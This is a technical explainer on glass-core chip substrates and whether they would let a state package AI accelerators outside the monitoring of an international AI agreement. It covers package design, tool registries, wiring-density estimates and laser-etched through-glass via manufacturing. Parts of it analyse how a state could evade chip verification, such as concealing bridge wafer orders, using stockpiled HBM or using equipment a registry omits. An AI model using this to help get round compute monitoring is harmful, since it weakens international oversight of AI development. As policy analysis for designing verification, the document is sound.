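# Glass-core substrates as a possible unmonitored packaging route for AI chips

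## What is a glass-core substrate, and why might an AI agreement monitor chip packaging?

A glass-core substrate is a base for computer chips with a solid sheet of glass at its centre. The chips in a modern processor sit on a wired base, called the package substrate, that connects their very fine wiring to the coarser wiring of a circuit board. The core of that base is today a laminate of resin and glass fibre. In a glass-core substrate, glass replaces the laminate and stays in the finished product. Copper in holes through the glass, known as through-glass vias, carries power and signals from one face to the other.

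The American chipmaker Intel announced its glass-core substrate in September 2023, and companies in South Korea, Japan and China have since set up pilot lines. None of them had put a glass core into a commercial product by the summer of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Glass substrate roadmaps examined*.

Packaging joins finished chips to one another and to a substrate. It is a late step in making an AI chip, and some proposals for international agreements on AI would have inspectors monitor it. Whether they could monitor a glass-core line as easily as an ordinary one depends on where the glass sits in the package and what it does there.

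### The layers of an AI accelerator's package

An AI accelerator is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. It looks like one large chip but is an assembly of many. The processor dies, each a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, sit at the top. Beside them are stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each stack has up to 16 memory dies on top of a base die, connected to it by vertical wires. The next generation of accelerators will have two or more processor dies surrounded by eight or more HBM stacks, according to *Next Generation Advanced Substrate Technologies for Heterogeneous Integration* (van Eisden, Khurana and colleagues, 2026), an article by members of a technical committee of the engineers' association IEEE.

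The memory has to sit close to the processor because AI models move so much data between the two. *A Review of Glass Substrate Technologies* (Nimbalkar, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) calls the rate of that movement the main bottleneck for further improvement in AI. A single HBM stack has 1,024 data lines, or 2,048 in the newest generation, and all of them must cross the few millimetres to the processor.

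Ordinary package substrates cannot carry wiring that dense. According to Van Eisden's group, current resin substrates have lines about 9 micrometres wide with gaps of 12 (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre), while engineers have made lines under 1 micrometre wide on silicon. So most designs add a layer called an interposer between the dies and the substrate. The interposer is usually a thin slab of silicon. Fine wiring on top links processor and memory, and vertical connections through the slab bring power and outside signals up from below. A cheaper design replaces the full slab with small pieces of wired silicon, called embedded bridges, placed only where two dies need to exchange data. Because each bridge is small, a defect in one wastes little silicon.

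The package substrate sits under the interposer. Its core makes it stiff and largely determines how much it expands when heated. The manufacturer adds build-up layers, which are alternating films of insulation and copper wiring, to both faces of the core. The interposer or the dies attach to a grid of solder bumps on the top face. The substrate spreads the connections out from the spacing of the bumps, around 100 micrometres, to a wider spacing that a circuit board can accept. It also distributes power, which now exceeds a kilowatt in some packages, and has to keep everything above it flat. Solder balls on its underside connect it to the circuit board, which links the package to the power supply and the rest of the computer.

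### Three uses of glass

A glass core is only one of the ways in which chip factories use glass, and the others are easy to confuse with it.

The oldest use of glass in chip packaging is as a carrier. Thin wafers and half-built packages are too floppy to process alone, so a factory fixes them to a rigid glass plate and removes it afterwards, and none of that glass reaches the customer. In fan-out packaging, a common method, workers build up dies, moulding compound and wiring on the carrier, according to 3D InCites, a trade publication on chip packaging. Carriers are already common, and Microwave Journal's *Glass as a Versatile Platform for Advanced Packaging and RF Systems* says they have helped the supply chain for other uses of glass mature, since a firm can justify buying glass-handling equipment for carriers alone.

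Glass can also serve as the interposer, replacing the silicon slab between the dies and the substrate. This glass stays in the product, and in most designs an ordinary resin-core substrate still lies underneath. Van Eisden and co-authors give a typical interposer thickness of 100 to 300 micrometres. They judge glass interposers more mature than glass cores because factories often make the interposers on round wafers with techniques borrowed from silicon.

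The glass core replaces the resin laminate. It is thicker, typically 600 micrometres to 1 millimetre, and manufacturers make it on rectangular panels, often about 510 by 515 mm. The build-up layers on either side and the basic method of making them remain much the same. Cha Yong-ho, an analyst at LS Securities who visited a glass-core factory in 2024, told The Korea Herald (2026) that glass is the next stage of the existing substrate business rather than a separate theme.

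News reports use "glass substrate" for any of these. TrendForce's *Glass Substrates Are Breaking Through the AI Chip Packaging Bottleneck* (2026) uses the term for both cores and interposers, though it defines each. The glassmaker SCHOTT's *Driving the semicon revolution* offers carrier panels and core glass side by side. Tom's Hardware's survey of glass-core programmes includes a study by Rapidus, a Japanese chipmaker, of packaging on 600 mm glass panels, whereas TrendForce expects Rapidus to release a glass interposer. An inspector or intelligence analyst who reads that a company has ordered equipment for "glass substrates" may therefore not be able to tell whether the production line will make permanent cores or use glass as a temporary carrier for conventional packages.

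### Why firms want glass

Most of the interest in glass-core substrates comes from one mechanical problem, warping under heat. Two bonded layers bend when heated if one expands more than the other. The soldering that attaches chips to a substrate peaks at roughly 240 to 260 °C. If the substrate bows at that point, some bumps do not meet their pads, or they join and then crack as the package cools. The problem is worse in large packages, and packages are growing fast. TrendForce estimates reported by Tom's Hardware put Nvidia's Blackwell package at about 2,739 square millimetres and the coming Rubin Ultra at about 7,470.

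Silicon expands by about 2.6 parts per million for each degree. By changing the composition of glass, makers can set its expansion anywhere from about 3 to 10 parts per million. A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Take a package 100 mm wide, heat it by 225 degrees, and look at the 50 mm from its centre to its edge:

$$\Delta L = \alpha \, L \, \Delta T$$

where $\alpha$ is the expansion per degree, $L$ the length and $\Delta T$ the change in temperature. Free silicon of that length grows by about 29 micrometres. Glass at 3 parts per million grows by 34, a mismatch of 5 micrometres. Glass at 10 parts per million grows by 113, a mismatch of more than 80, which is close to the whole distance between one solder bump and the next. So a glass core does not solve the problem merely by being glass; the maker has to choose the right one. Nor is the lowest figure always best. The circuit board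 below expands more than silicon does, and van Eisden and colleagues report that silicon interposers and silicon cores run into trouble at exactly that joint when they get large. A glass that matched silicon perfectly would presumably move the strain down to the board.

Glass is also stiffer than the laminate, so a core of the same thickness bends less. It is uniform and returns to its original dimensions after each heating, while a resin core shifts slightly every time the factory cures another insulating film. This makes it easier to line up each wiring layer with the one beneath. The holes can also sit closer together in glass. A mechanical drill needs a spacing of at least about 100 micrometres in a resin core, but lasers and etching can achieve a smaller spacing in glass.

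Sources differ on how much flatter glass-core substrates are than resin ones. Tom's Hardware says that glass cores cut warpage by about half, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Glass Substrates Gain Momentum* gives the same reduction along with 35% better positional accuracy. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *玻璃基板概念股全噴漲停！群創、友達搶進 專家示警：1環節卡死恐白忙*, puts the bow of a 300 mm square panel after build-up at 50 to 200 micrometres with a glass core and 200 to 500 with a resin one. These ranges meet at 200 micrometres, so the flattest resin panels may be as flat as the most warped glass ones.

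The most quoted figures come from a 2023 press release, in which Intel claimed 50% less distortion of the wiring pattern and said that a tenfold increase in the density of connections was "possible". Intel included no measurements, and it planned the product for later in the decade. 聯合新聞網 describes the figures as the material's potential, not results from mass production, which seems right.

The evidence on whether glass stays flat is mixed. *Designing High-Performance and Thermally Feasible Multi-Chiplet Architectures enabled by Non-bendable Glass Interposer* (2025) reports that glass interposers warp ten times as much as silicon ones, enough to make them impractical above a certain size. Van Eisden's group, by contrast, gives glass and silicon the same top rating for warpage. The disagreement matters less for glass cores, because they are several times thicker than interposers and compete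 with resin, not silicon.

Manufacturers examined glass years ago and set it aside as too expensive, according to *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026). One economic argument for its return is that rectangular panels waste less area than round wafers. Large dies can use over 75% of a panel, compared with roughly 50% of a 300 mm wafer. This favors replacing silicon interposers, which are made from wafers, but a glass core gains little because factories already make resin substrates on panels. Clark Tseng of SEMI, the chip industry's trade group, told The Korea Herald that glass cores are "one possible solution" for future high-end packages.

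### Counting chips, factories and machines

An agreement to limit AI development needs something that outsiders can check. Software is easy to copy and leaves little trace. Chips are easier to monitor, since training a leading AI model takes thousands of expensive, specialised ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty whose limits on computing depend on knowing where existing chips are and tracking new ones.

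The number of chips in a country should equal the number it declared at the start, plus those it has made or imported since, minus those it has exported or destroyed under supervision. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from forbidden uses, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding chips that a state has hidden. These tasks depend on one another. If every new chip is monitored, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when a state joins, but if some new chips escape monitoring, they have to keep searching indefinitely.

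Searching is the hardest of these jobs. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, but think they might miss smaller ones. Counting chips where they are made is much easier, because few places make them. Three companies produce HBM, one Dutch firm, ASML, builds the most advanced lithography machines, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates both the production of advanced processor dies and the packaging of leading accelerators.

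Packaging is an attractive place to count chips because it combines separate processor and memory dies into one usable accelerator. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that firms document each transfer of components along the supply chain, and that inspectors visit chip factories to check their claimed capacity and look for unauthorised production. The same method would work at a packaging plant. If 1,000 processor dies go in and 900 finished packages come out, the plant should be able to show inspectors 100 rejects.

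All of this works only at factories that the inspectors know about. To help find others, an agreement can track manufacturing machines, as Koopmanschap and Barten suggest for chip-making equipment. The agreement would keep a tool registry, which is a list of machines whose sale, location and use the parties must declare. The registry is meant to expose undeclared lines, which are production lines that a state hides from the inspectors or fails to report. A state that wants a secret packaging plant must acquire bonders (the machines that place and join chips). If the registry covers bonders, inspectors should be able to detect the purchase even if they don't know about the plant.

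But whoever writes the list will base it on the production methods they know. A registry designed around silicon interposers would naturally name the tools used to make them. A glass-core line uses lasers, etching baths and plating lines, many of which are similar to machines that display and circuit-board makers buy. Cha described the process to the Korea Herald as about 50% substrate-making, 30% display and 20% semiconductor. By that estimate, most of the process would come from industries whose tools a list of chip-making equipment may barely cover.

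An unforeseen packaging method could help a state finish AI chips undetected, but the state would still need processor and memory dies, which a packaging line does not make. It would have to stockpile them, divert them or make them in an uncounted factory. Using glass would also have to let the state skip a step that the registry covers. A glass core replaces the resin laminate, which lies below the fine wiring between processor and memory.

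## Which packaging steps would a glass core let a state avoid?

The packaging steps a state could avoid depend on what links the processor to its memory. A glass core sits too low in the package to do this, so engineers must make the link another way, and their choice determines which machines a factory needs. They can put an ordinary silicon interposer on top of the glass, set small silicon bridges into it, or make the wiring in its build-up layers fine enough to link the dies directly. A glass interposer is a separate product, but it is included here because it replaces silicon most directly.

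The table shows what a state would still have to make or acquire for each design. Silicon-via etching cuts holes through a slab of silicon for vertical copper connections. Fine lithography here means printing lines of about 2 micrometres or less, which an ordinary substrate factory cannot do. The table omits the silicon vias in HBM stacks because they come already made inside the stack.

| Design | Processor wafers | HBM | Silicon-via etching | Fine lithography | Bonders | Build-up line |
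|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass core under a silicon interposer | Needed | Needed | Needed for the interposer | Needed, on silicon wafers | Needed | Needed |
| Glass core with embedded silicon bridges | Needed | Needed | Not needed for plain bridges; needed for the newest type | Needed, on a few silicon wafers | Needed, also to place the bridges | Needed |
| Glass core whose build-up wiring links the dies | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Needed, on large panels | Needed | Needed, with much finer lines |
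| Glass interposer on a separate substrate | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Needed, on glass | Needed | Needed for the substrate below |

### A silicon interposer on a glass core

A glass core with a silicon interposer on top avoids none of the interposer steps. The state still has to make or buy the interposer wafers, which cost around $10,000 each according to Tom's Hardware, about as much as a wafer of fairly advanced processors. Large interposers are also awkward to make, because a lithography machine can expose only about 858 square millimetres at once, an area called a reticle. To make anything bigger, the factory has to join several exposures precisely. Intel's *Systems Foundry for the AI Era* calls this stitching "complex and expensive".

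AnandTech's *Intel Shows Off Work on Next-Gen Glass Core Substrates* reports that the tenfold gain in connection density Intel advertised for glass applies to through-glass vias. These run vertically through the core, while the wires from processor to memory run sideways above it, so more vias would not make that wiring denser. A state trying to hide a packaging line would gain nothing from this design, because it would need every tool of a conventional interposer plant as well as the glass equipment.

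### Silicon bridges in a glass core

Embedded bridges remove the interposer. To make Intel's version, the embedded multi-die interconnect bridge (EMIB), the factory makes a cavity in the substrate, glues the bridge into it and adds more build-up layers, according to Intel's *EMIB Product Brief* (2025). The dies need very closely spaced bumps only where they sit over a bridge, and can use coarser ones elsewhere.

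Intel showed a glass-core version at the NEPCON Japan trade fair on 22 January 2026. According to TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Presents First Thick-Core Glass Substrate with EMIB* (2026), the package measures 78 by 77 mm and has two bridges, ten wiring layers on each side of the core, and room for about 1,716 square millimetres of silicon, the area of two reticles. TrendForce's *Intel's No SeWaRe Glass Substrates* (2026) reports that the bumps were 45 micrometres apart. Tom's Hardware's *Intel patent embeds MicroLEDs in chip packaging* reports that Intel followed this in May with a 24-layer glass-core panel, also with two bridges.

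Some details of the January sample are uncertain because TrendForce took them from two other news sites. TrendForce and Tom's Hardware both describe two layers of glass, probably based on the label "10-2-10", but the middle number usually counts the copper layers on the two faces of a single core. They also place the bridges inside the glass. That is possible, since Intel engineers can make cavities in glass for embedded parts, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Packaging Technologies Redefine AI And HPC Scalability Limits At ECTC 2026*. But it would be an odd design if every fine connection then had to pass down through ten wiring layers and back up.

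Two bridges are also very few for an AI accelerator. Each HBM stack needs a dense link to a processor, and the processors need links to one another. TechPowerUp's *Intel Details EMIB-T Advanced Packaging for HBM4 and UCIe* describes planned packages with up to twelve HBM stacks and more than twenty bridges. The January sample showed that a package can combine bridges with a glass core, but it was far from a package that a state could use to build accelerators.

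The bridges are silicon, so somebody has to make them in a wafer factory, although not in large numbers. Ahmad, DC and colleagues (2026), in *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects*, describe an Intel test bridge of 3 by 18 mm, and a TSMC test package with four processor dies and eight HBM stacks on an interposer of 3.3 reticles. Suppose a state built the TSMC package with twelve bridges of the Intel size, one for each stack and four between the processors. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres:

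- An interposer of 3.3 reticles takes up about 2,830 square millimetres, so a wafer yields at most 25, and fewer in practice because large rectangles fit badly into a circle.
- A bridge takes up 54 square millimetres. Allowing for losses at the edge, a wafer might yield 1,100, enough for about 90 packages.

Ignoring defects, 10,000 packages would then need roughly 110 wafers of bridges, compared with at least 400 wafers of interposers. A wafer factory could plausibly hide an order for 110 wafers among those of its other customers. A state could also stockpile the bridges before an agreement came into force. Plain bridges contain only wiring, so an older factory could make them.

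The one weakness of plain bridges is power delivery. A plain bridge blocks the vertical path beneath it, so current for the circuits above has to flow around it. Intel's newer bridge, EMIB-T, has silicon vias that carry power straight through. Intel claims this reduces the voltage drop by 68 to 80%, according to Ahmad's group, who describe the design as Intel's route to HBM4E, the successor to HBM4. A state that wanted the newest memory might therefore still have to etch silicon vias, though on far less silicon than an interposer requires. With older memory, it could probably manage without them.

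A state does not need glass to avoid the interposer. Intel has produced EMIB packages, which have no interposer, in volume on resin substrates since 2017. Glass might allow larger packages. Ahmad and co-authors saw a 240 mm square EMIB-T sample at a conference in 2026 and noted that it was severely warped, a problem glass cores are meant to solve. But a state trying to avoid detection has no particular need for packages that large, and could build smaller ones on resin using EMIB.

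### Can the build-up wiring link the dies?

A package with neither an interposer nor bridges would let a state avoid the most silicon packaging steps. The build-up layers on the glass core would then have to carry every wire between processor and memory, and whether they could do so can largely be calculated.

If each line is $w$ micrometres wide and each gap is $s$, the number of lines that fit into a millimetre of one layer is

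$$n = \frac{1000}{w + s}$$

Lines and gaps 8 micrometres wide, a little finer than on current resin substrates, give 62.5 lines per millimetre, and narrowing both to 2 micrometres gives 250.

Siemens' *HBM3e and HBM4* (2026), a guide for chip designers, gives 1,024 data lines for a memory stack of HBM3e, the faster version of HBM3, and 2,048 for HBM4. If the lines leave the stack evenly along one edge of about 11 mm, there are 93 per millimetre for HBM3e and 186 for HBM4. The 11 mm is only a rough figure for the width of a stack, and the densities would double if the lines used half of it.

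Besides data lines, the memory interface needs lines for commands, clocks, error signals and spares. JEDEC's *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) DRAM* (2015), an early version of the industry standard, lists 212 signal bumps for each channel, of which 128 carry data, so the full interface has about 1.66 times as many signals as data lines. The ratio has changed somewhat since then, but the old one is good enough for an estimate. HBM3 drops one group of control signals and adds two error-correction signals for each half-channel, according to Synopsys' *What Designers Need to Know About HBM3*. It also divides the same 1,024 data lines among twice as many channels, each with its own commands.

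| | HBM3 | HBM4 |
|---|---|---|
| Data lines per mm of edge | 93 | 186 |
| All signals per mm of edge | 154 | 308 |
| Signal layers needed at 8 micrometres | 3 | 5 |
| Signal layers needed at 2 micrometres | 1 | 2 |

Fast signals in neighbouring wires disturb one another, so designers put grounded metal between them. In the research processor described in *Occamy* (2025), which uses the older HBM2E, every second layer of the interposer holds ground shields. Samsung's design for HBM4E has one ground layer for every two signal layers, according to Ahmad's team. If every second layer is ground, HBM4 needs ten layers at 8 micrometres and four at 2 micrometres. Intel's January sample has ten layers on its upper side, so at 8 micrometres none would be left for power or anything else.

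By this count, 8-micrometre wiring looks difficult for HBM4 and feasible for HBM3, but real designs suggest that the count is too generous. The memory wires in Occamy repeat every 4.1 micrometres, so a single layer could carry nearly 2,700 of them across 11 mm, far more than the memory has. Yet the engineers report that the routed areas are almost full, evidently because the wires bunch together in part of the edge. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the chip designer Marvell uses nine routing layers at 2 micrometres for a link with the bandwidth of HBM4E, where the simple estimate gives four. With 8-micrometre wiring, the same layout would need something like 36 layers.

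Bump spacing is a tighter limit than the lines. *PlaceIT* (2025) gives the usual bump spacing on a resin substrate as 150 to 200 micrometres and treats this as a severe restriction on how many connections a die can have. *Cost-Aware Exploration for Chiplet-Based Architecture with Advanced Packaging Technologies* (2022) assumes 45 micrometres for dies on a silicon interposer. It leaves ordinary substrates out of its HBM comparison because their bumps are too far apart for the memory's interface to fit under the stack. A buyer of standard HBM cannot rearrange the pads to suit the substrate, because the standard fixes their positions.

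Closely spaced pads also leave little room for wires to run out between them. If pads 25 micrometres across are spaced 45 micrometres apart, centre to centre, the gap between neighbours is 20 micrometres. That is too narrow for one 8-micrometre line with an 8-micrometre space on either side, which needs 24, but four 2-micrometre lines with 2-micrometre spaces would fit. At the 55-micrometre spacing used in early EMIB products, one 8-micrometre line would fit. The pad size is an assumption, but no reasonable value would leave much room for 8-micrometre wiring.

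A glass core with ordinary build-up wiring is very unlikely to carry a full HBM4 interface, and could carry HBM3 only with difficulty. The design becomes realistic with 2-micrometre wiring. *FoldedHexaTorus* (2025), a comparison of ways to connect dies, says glass substrates could allow finer wires and bumps than resin, but still ranks silicon interposers higher for bandwidth.

### Using fewer wires

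A state could also try to reduce the number of wires, for example by sending the same data through fewer, faster lines. Marvell's link has 1,024 lines at 32 gigabits per second each, which carry as much data as 2,048 lines at 16. It also shortens the path between processor and memory from 6.5 mm to 1.5 mm. Yogananda and Li (2026), in *Beyond Host-Side Control*, modelled a similar change for HBM4 and found that it would free 61% of the processor edge that each stack now occupies. Nvidia has announced that Feynman, a future generation of its processors, will use customised HBM, so the approach is likely to spread.

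Both versions require a new base die at the bottom of the memory stack, which a logic-chip factory makes and the memory producer builds into the stack. Stacks that a state had bought or hidden earlier would still have the old interface. A state that controlled its own HBM production could adopt the narrower link, but it would then need another kind of advanced die.

Alternatively, a designer could connect only some of the memory's channels. This should work electrically, because the 2015 JEDEC standard makes each channel independent. But a channel can't access another channel's data, so connecting only half of them would halve both the usable memory and its speed. HBM is too scarce for this to be an attractive option.

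### Would a registry list the lithography?

If 2-micrometre wiring is what makes a bridge-free glass core work, the obvious machine to register is the one that prints it. Whether an agreement would cover that machine depends on how it defines lithography. Its drafters might well start from existing export controls, which concentrate on advanced machines for wafers. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) discusses the American rules on immersion lithography, a technique for features tens of nanometres across. A registry that set its resolution threshold with processors in mind would not cover a packaging machine that prints features of 2 micrometres, or 2,000 nanometres.

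A separate entry could list machines that print lines of 2 micrometres or less on large panels. This would cover the bridge-free design, but also a good deal of equipment in display factories, which routinely make circuits on large sheets of glass. There would be many declarations, most of them unrelated to AI, so inspectors would have to check what else a site had bought, especially bonders.

Fine lines are also hard to print on a panel half a metre wide. Finer lines need a flatter surface to keep all of it in focus, and each layer has to line up with the one below. Glass has an advantage over resin here, but Intel is still evaluating lithography for very large substrates because alignment is a problem, according to Ahmad and co-authors. A state that took this route would be replacing a mature silicon process with a panel process that leading firms are still developing.

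### Replacing the interposer itself

A glass interposer avoids both the silicon slab and the etching of vias through it. The factory instead makes holes in thin glass and prints fine wiring on top. Of the four designs, this one avoids the most monitored silicon steps without requiring a substrate factory to print far finer lines than it does now, because the fine wiring stays on the interposer. The glass product that best fits the worry about an unmonitored route therefore need not involve a glass core, and a registry entry for "glass-core substrate equipment" could miss it.

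Heat is a drawback of glass, which conducts it poorly and so does not help to spread it as silicon does. *Designing High-Performance and Thermally Feasible Multi-Chiplet Architectures enabled by Non-bendable Glass Interposer* examines designs with some dies embedded in the glass, beneath the memory. This shortens the connections, but heat becomes a critical bottleneck that gets worse with each added die. A state could run its accelerators more slowly to keep them cool, though this would reduce their computing power somewhat.

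Resin can also replace silicon in the interposer. Marvell's nine-layer link runs on an interposer made of resin films and copper, and TSMC has a resin version of CoWoS, its method for mounting processors and memory on a shared interposer. An agreement that covered only silicon interposers would therefore not cover these existing products, even before any glass product reaches the market.

### Dies, memory and bonders

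Three of the four designs can do without a full silicon interposer, but all four still need finished processor dies, HBM stacks and a machine to attach them. The term "bypass" is therefore accurate only for the full interposer.

Attachment may even become more demanding. For a package with two processors and eight HBM stacks, a plant using an interposer places ten dies and then joins the interposer to the substrate, which takes eleven operations. With bridges, it places the ten dies and sets nine bridges into cavities, for a total of nineteen, if there is one bridge for each stack and one between the processors. A glass core with fine build-up wiring needs ten placements, one fewer operation than with an interposer. Intel's brief likewise describes EMIB as changing how the substrate is made, while assembly follows standard steps.

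Bonding also gets harder as the bumps shrink. According to Semiconductor Engineering, Intel's 2026 research programme includes glass cores and several projects on thermo-compression bonding, in which a machine presses a die into place while heating it. Ahmad's group expects short circuits and failed joints to become much more likely below a bump spacing of 25 micrometres, so that placement accuracy limits the design more than the wiring in the bridge does. A state would not need spacing that fine. It could stay at 45 or 55 micrometres and use older bonders, which a registry of only the newest machines would not cover.

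Memory is probably harder to get, and a glass line would not increase its supply. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make 97% of all HBM, according to AI Frontiers, and it accounts for about half the production cost of an AI chip. AI Frontiers estimates, with high uncertainty, that Chinese producers could make enough HBM in 2026 for about 600,000 accelerators comparable to Nvidia's H100.

A state could use stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to package AI chips, at least for a time. Chinese firms reportedly bought some 13 million HBM stacks from Samsung before American restrictions took effect in December 2024, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators. Several Taiwanese companies later reportedly attached HBM loosely to very simple processors, which passed the export rules, so that buyers in China could remove the memory. An agreement that counted only finished accelerators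 would miss both supplies. To cover them, opening declarations would have to include loose HBM stacks and unpackaged processor dies, and inspectors would need to check that memory sold inside other products stayed there.

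## How is a glass core made, and what equipment does it need?

A factory makes glass cores on panels of about 510 by 515 mm and cuts the panels into separate substrates at the end. SEMI's *Glass Core Substrates* (2026) lists twenty steps, from the bare sheet through hole-making, copper plating, polishing and build-up to the final cut. Cha, the analyst who toured a glass-core factory, counted some 190 steps before inspection, according to The Korea Herald. The two counts are compatible because six of SEMI's steps repeat for every build-up layer and its list omits the washing, drying and checking in between.

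### Choosing and thinning the glass

*The Role of LIDE Technology in Enhanced Glass Micro-Processing* (Noack, 2025), a presentation for the German laser maker LPKF, gives a typical core thickness of 800 micrometres. It lists the thermal expansion of core glass as about 7 parts per million per degree, compared with 3 for interposer glass. SEMI describes core glass's expansion as close to silicon's, which would be nearer 3, so firms have evidently not settled on one type of glass.

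The composition also affects how the glass behaves in later steps. In *Process Integration and Reliability Challenges of Through-Glass Vias for Glass-Based Advanced Packaging*, Park, Jo and colleagues (2026) consider alkali-free glasses attractive for packaging because they keep their dimensions and contain few ions that could drift under a voltage. Fused silica, which is nearly pure silicon dioxide, weakens fast signals very little but is hard and expensive to work.

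Next, the factory brings the sheet to the right thickness and washes it. *Preparation Process of Through Glass Via Based on Laser Induced Deep Etching* (Xing, Che and colleagues, 2025) describes this sequence at a subsidiary of the Chinese display maker BOE. Display factories already thin and wash large sheets of glass for screens, so neither machine would seem unusual there.

### Weakening the glass with a laser

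Most producers make the holes by laser-induced etching. A laser weakens the glass along a thin line where each hole will go, and a chemical bath then dissolves the weakened glass. LPKF calls its version laser-induced deep etching (LIDE).

The laser has to act inside glass that is transparent to it, so a weak beam would pass straight through. An ultrafast laser packs its energy into a pulse lasting a few trillionths of a second or less. The pulse is so intense that electrons in the glass absorb several photons at once, which almost never happens in ordinary light. The glass therefore absorbs energy only where the beam is brightest, and the pulse ends before much heat can spread.

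Machines for this job often shape the laser light into a Bessel beam, which stays narrow over a much longer distance than light focused by an ordinary lens, so one pulse can alter the glass from face to face. According to Noack, a single pulse is enough for glass up to 1 mm thick. Xing and colleagues explain that the pulse changes the strength and angle of the bonds between silicon and oxygen and leaves a very fine channel. The changed bonds react more readily, and the channel lets liquid in. *Structured light for ultrafast laser micro- and nanoprocessing* (2020) reports channels only 500 nanometres wide, with no visible taper, after one pulse.

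The machine is a laser above a moving table. LPKF's *Advanced Packaging* describes a model for development and pilot lines that accepts glass panels of 515 by 510 mm, 0.1 to 1.1 mm thick, and places each feature to within 5 micrometres. LPKF offers the same model for making sensors and other tiny mechanical devices.

Other industries use the method too. *Selective laser etching of displays* (2024) describes shaping the edges of Gorilla Glass, the cover glass of many phones. CMM Magazine's *new product launch by plan optik and 4jet* mentions through-glass vias in borderless displays. LPKF's *The Power of LIDE* lists fluid channels for optical devices and biosensors as another use.

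### Etching and the shape of the hole

The whole panel goes into the bath, so all the holes open together. The usual liquid is hydrofluoric acid, which turns the silicon dioxide in glass into a soluble compound:

$$\mathrm{SiO_2 + 6\,HF \rightarrow H_2SiF_6 + 2\,H_2O}$$

Hot sodium or potassium hydroxide also works, but more slowly. In *Through Glass Via (TGV) Etching on Glass Core Substrates*, Govindarajulu, Tao and colleagues (2025) describe a production machine that holds twelve panels at a time. Its controls keep the bath within 1 °C of the set temperature and add fresh chemicals as the old ones weaken. Their firm, YES, has also demonstrated its panel-handling equipment on the copper-clad laminate used in ordinary substrates.

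Both liquids attack ordinary glass as well as the weakened line. The ratio between the two rates is the etch selectivity, and it largely determines the shape of the hole. Suppose the liquid works its way in from both faces and meets in the middle of a sheet of thickness $T$. While it does so, it is also widening the openings at the surface. If the selectivity is $S$, the openings end up wider than the waist by about

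$$D_{\text{opening}} - D_{\text{waist}} \approx \frac{T}{S}$$

and the walls lean by an angle $\theta$ with $\tan\theta \approx 1/S$. The result is an hourglass.

Govindarajulu's group says that the weakened glass dissolves at least five times as fast as the rest. In a core 800 micrometres thick, a selectivity of exactly five would make the openings 160 micrometres wider than the waist, and holes 100 micrometres apart would merge. A selectivity of 50 would reduce the difference to 16 micrometres. The aspect ratio, which is a hole's depth divided by its width, cannot exceed the selectivity $S$, because the opening in a core of thickness $T$ is at least $T/S$ wide. Since the group reports aspect ratios of up to 20, its selectivity must often be well above five.

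Xing and colleagues at BOE etched six kinds of glass, each 560 micrometres thick, in hot sodium hydroxide. The openings were 47 to 63 micrometres wide, and the walls leaned by 0.8 to 3.8 degrees, which corresponds to selectivities of about 15 to 70. All six glasses expanded by less than 4 parts per million per degree, so the results may not carry over to a core glass that expands by 7. *Void-Free Through-Glass Vias for Multilayer Surface-Electrode Ion Traps* (2026) cites much higher selectivities for fused silica, up to 1,400 and 3,000. In that project, which concerned parts for physics experiments, researchers etched 19,360 holes in one small wafer, and every hole opened.

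After the liquid has etched through the glass, the factory leaves the panel in the bath until the holes are wide enough. One of BOE's glasses dissolved at 5 micrometres an hour in sodium hydroxide and 60 in hydrofluoric acid. Making a hole 60 micrometres wide means removing about 30 micrometres from its wall, which would take about six hours in sodium hydroxide or half an hour in hydrofluoric acid. Each face of the panel loses a similar amount, so an 800-micrometre core has to start at around 860 micrometres. The loss must be even, because any unevenness carries through to the layers added later. When Govindarajulu's group etched 75 micrometres from a 500-micrometre panel, the remaining thickness varied by 5 micrometres.

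The faster bath makes worse holes. Fresh acid has to diffuse down a narrow hole while dissolved glass diffuses out. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Advances in Morphology Control of Through-Glass via Wet Etching*, compare the two speeds with a ratio called the Damköhler number:

$$\mathrm{Da} = \frac{k_s L}{D_{\text{eff}}}$$

Here $k_s$ is the speed of the reaction at the glass surface, $L$ the depth of the hole and $D_{\text{eff}}$ the rate of diffusion. When the number is large, the acid reacts near the openings and little of it reaches the middle, so the hole has a narrow waist. BOE's holes followed this pattern, with straighter walls after etching in sodium hydroxide than in hydrofluoric acid. Stirring helps, and Zhang and Liu cite an experiment in which ultrasound and a moving panel kept the variation in diameter below 1% across more than 26,000 holes.

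Zhang and Liu still regard hydrofluoric acid as the main etchant and alkaline baths as a supplement, because alkalis are slow and work poorly on some glasses. That is probably right for a commercial factory. A state making a few panels for its own use might prefer to wait six hours for straighter holes, especially since sodium hydroxide is a much more common purchase than hydrofluoric acid.

The highest reported aspect ratios (a hole's depth divided by its width) are not from glass cores. Zhang and Liu report ratios from 11.7 to 61.3 in fused silica. Nimbalkar and colleagues show holes 10 micrometres wide through 500 micrometres of glass, a ratio of 50. They also list the range of the Japanese glassmaker AGC as holes 20 to 150 micrometres wide, spaced at twice their diameter, in glass up to 500 micrometres thick. Cores are thicker but do not need such fine holes. If the spacing is 100 micrometres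 and the holes are half that width, their aspect ratio in an 800-micrometre core is 16. Doubling both the spacing and the width reduces the ratio to 8. Govindarajulu's group has etched holes in a range that includes both ratios.

### Drilling without a bath

A laser can also remove the glass directly. Carbon dioxide lasers melt and vaporise it with infrared light, which glass absorbs strongly. Ultraviolet excimer lasers break its chemical bonds and cause less stress, according to Nimbalkar's group. Gigaphoton (2025), a maker of excimer lasers, reports drilling holes 20 micrometres wide through 1.1 mm of glass without etching.

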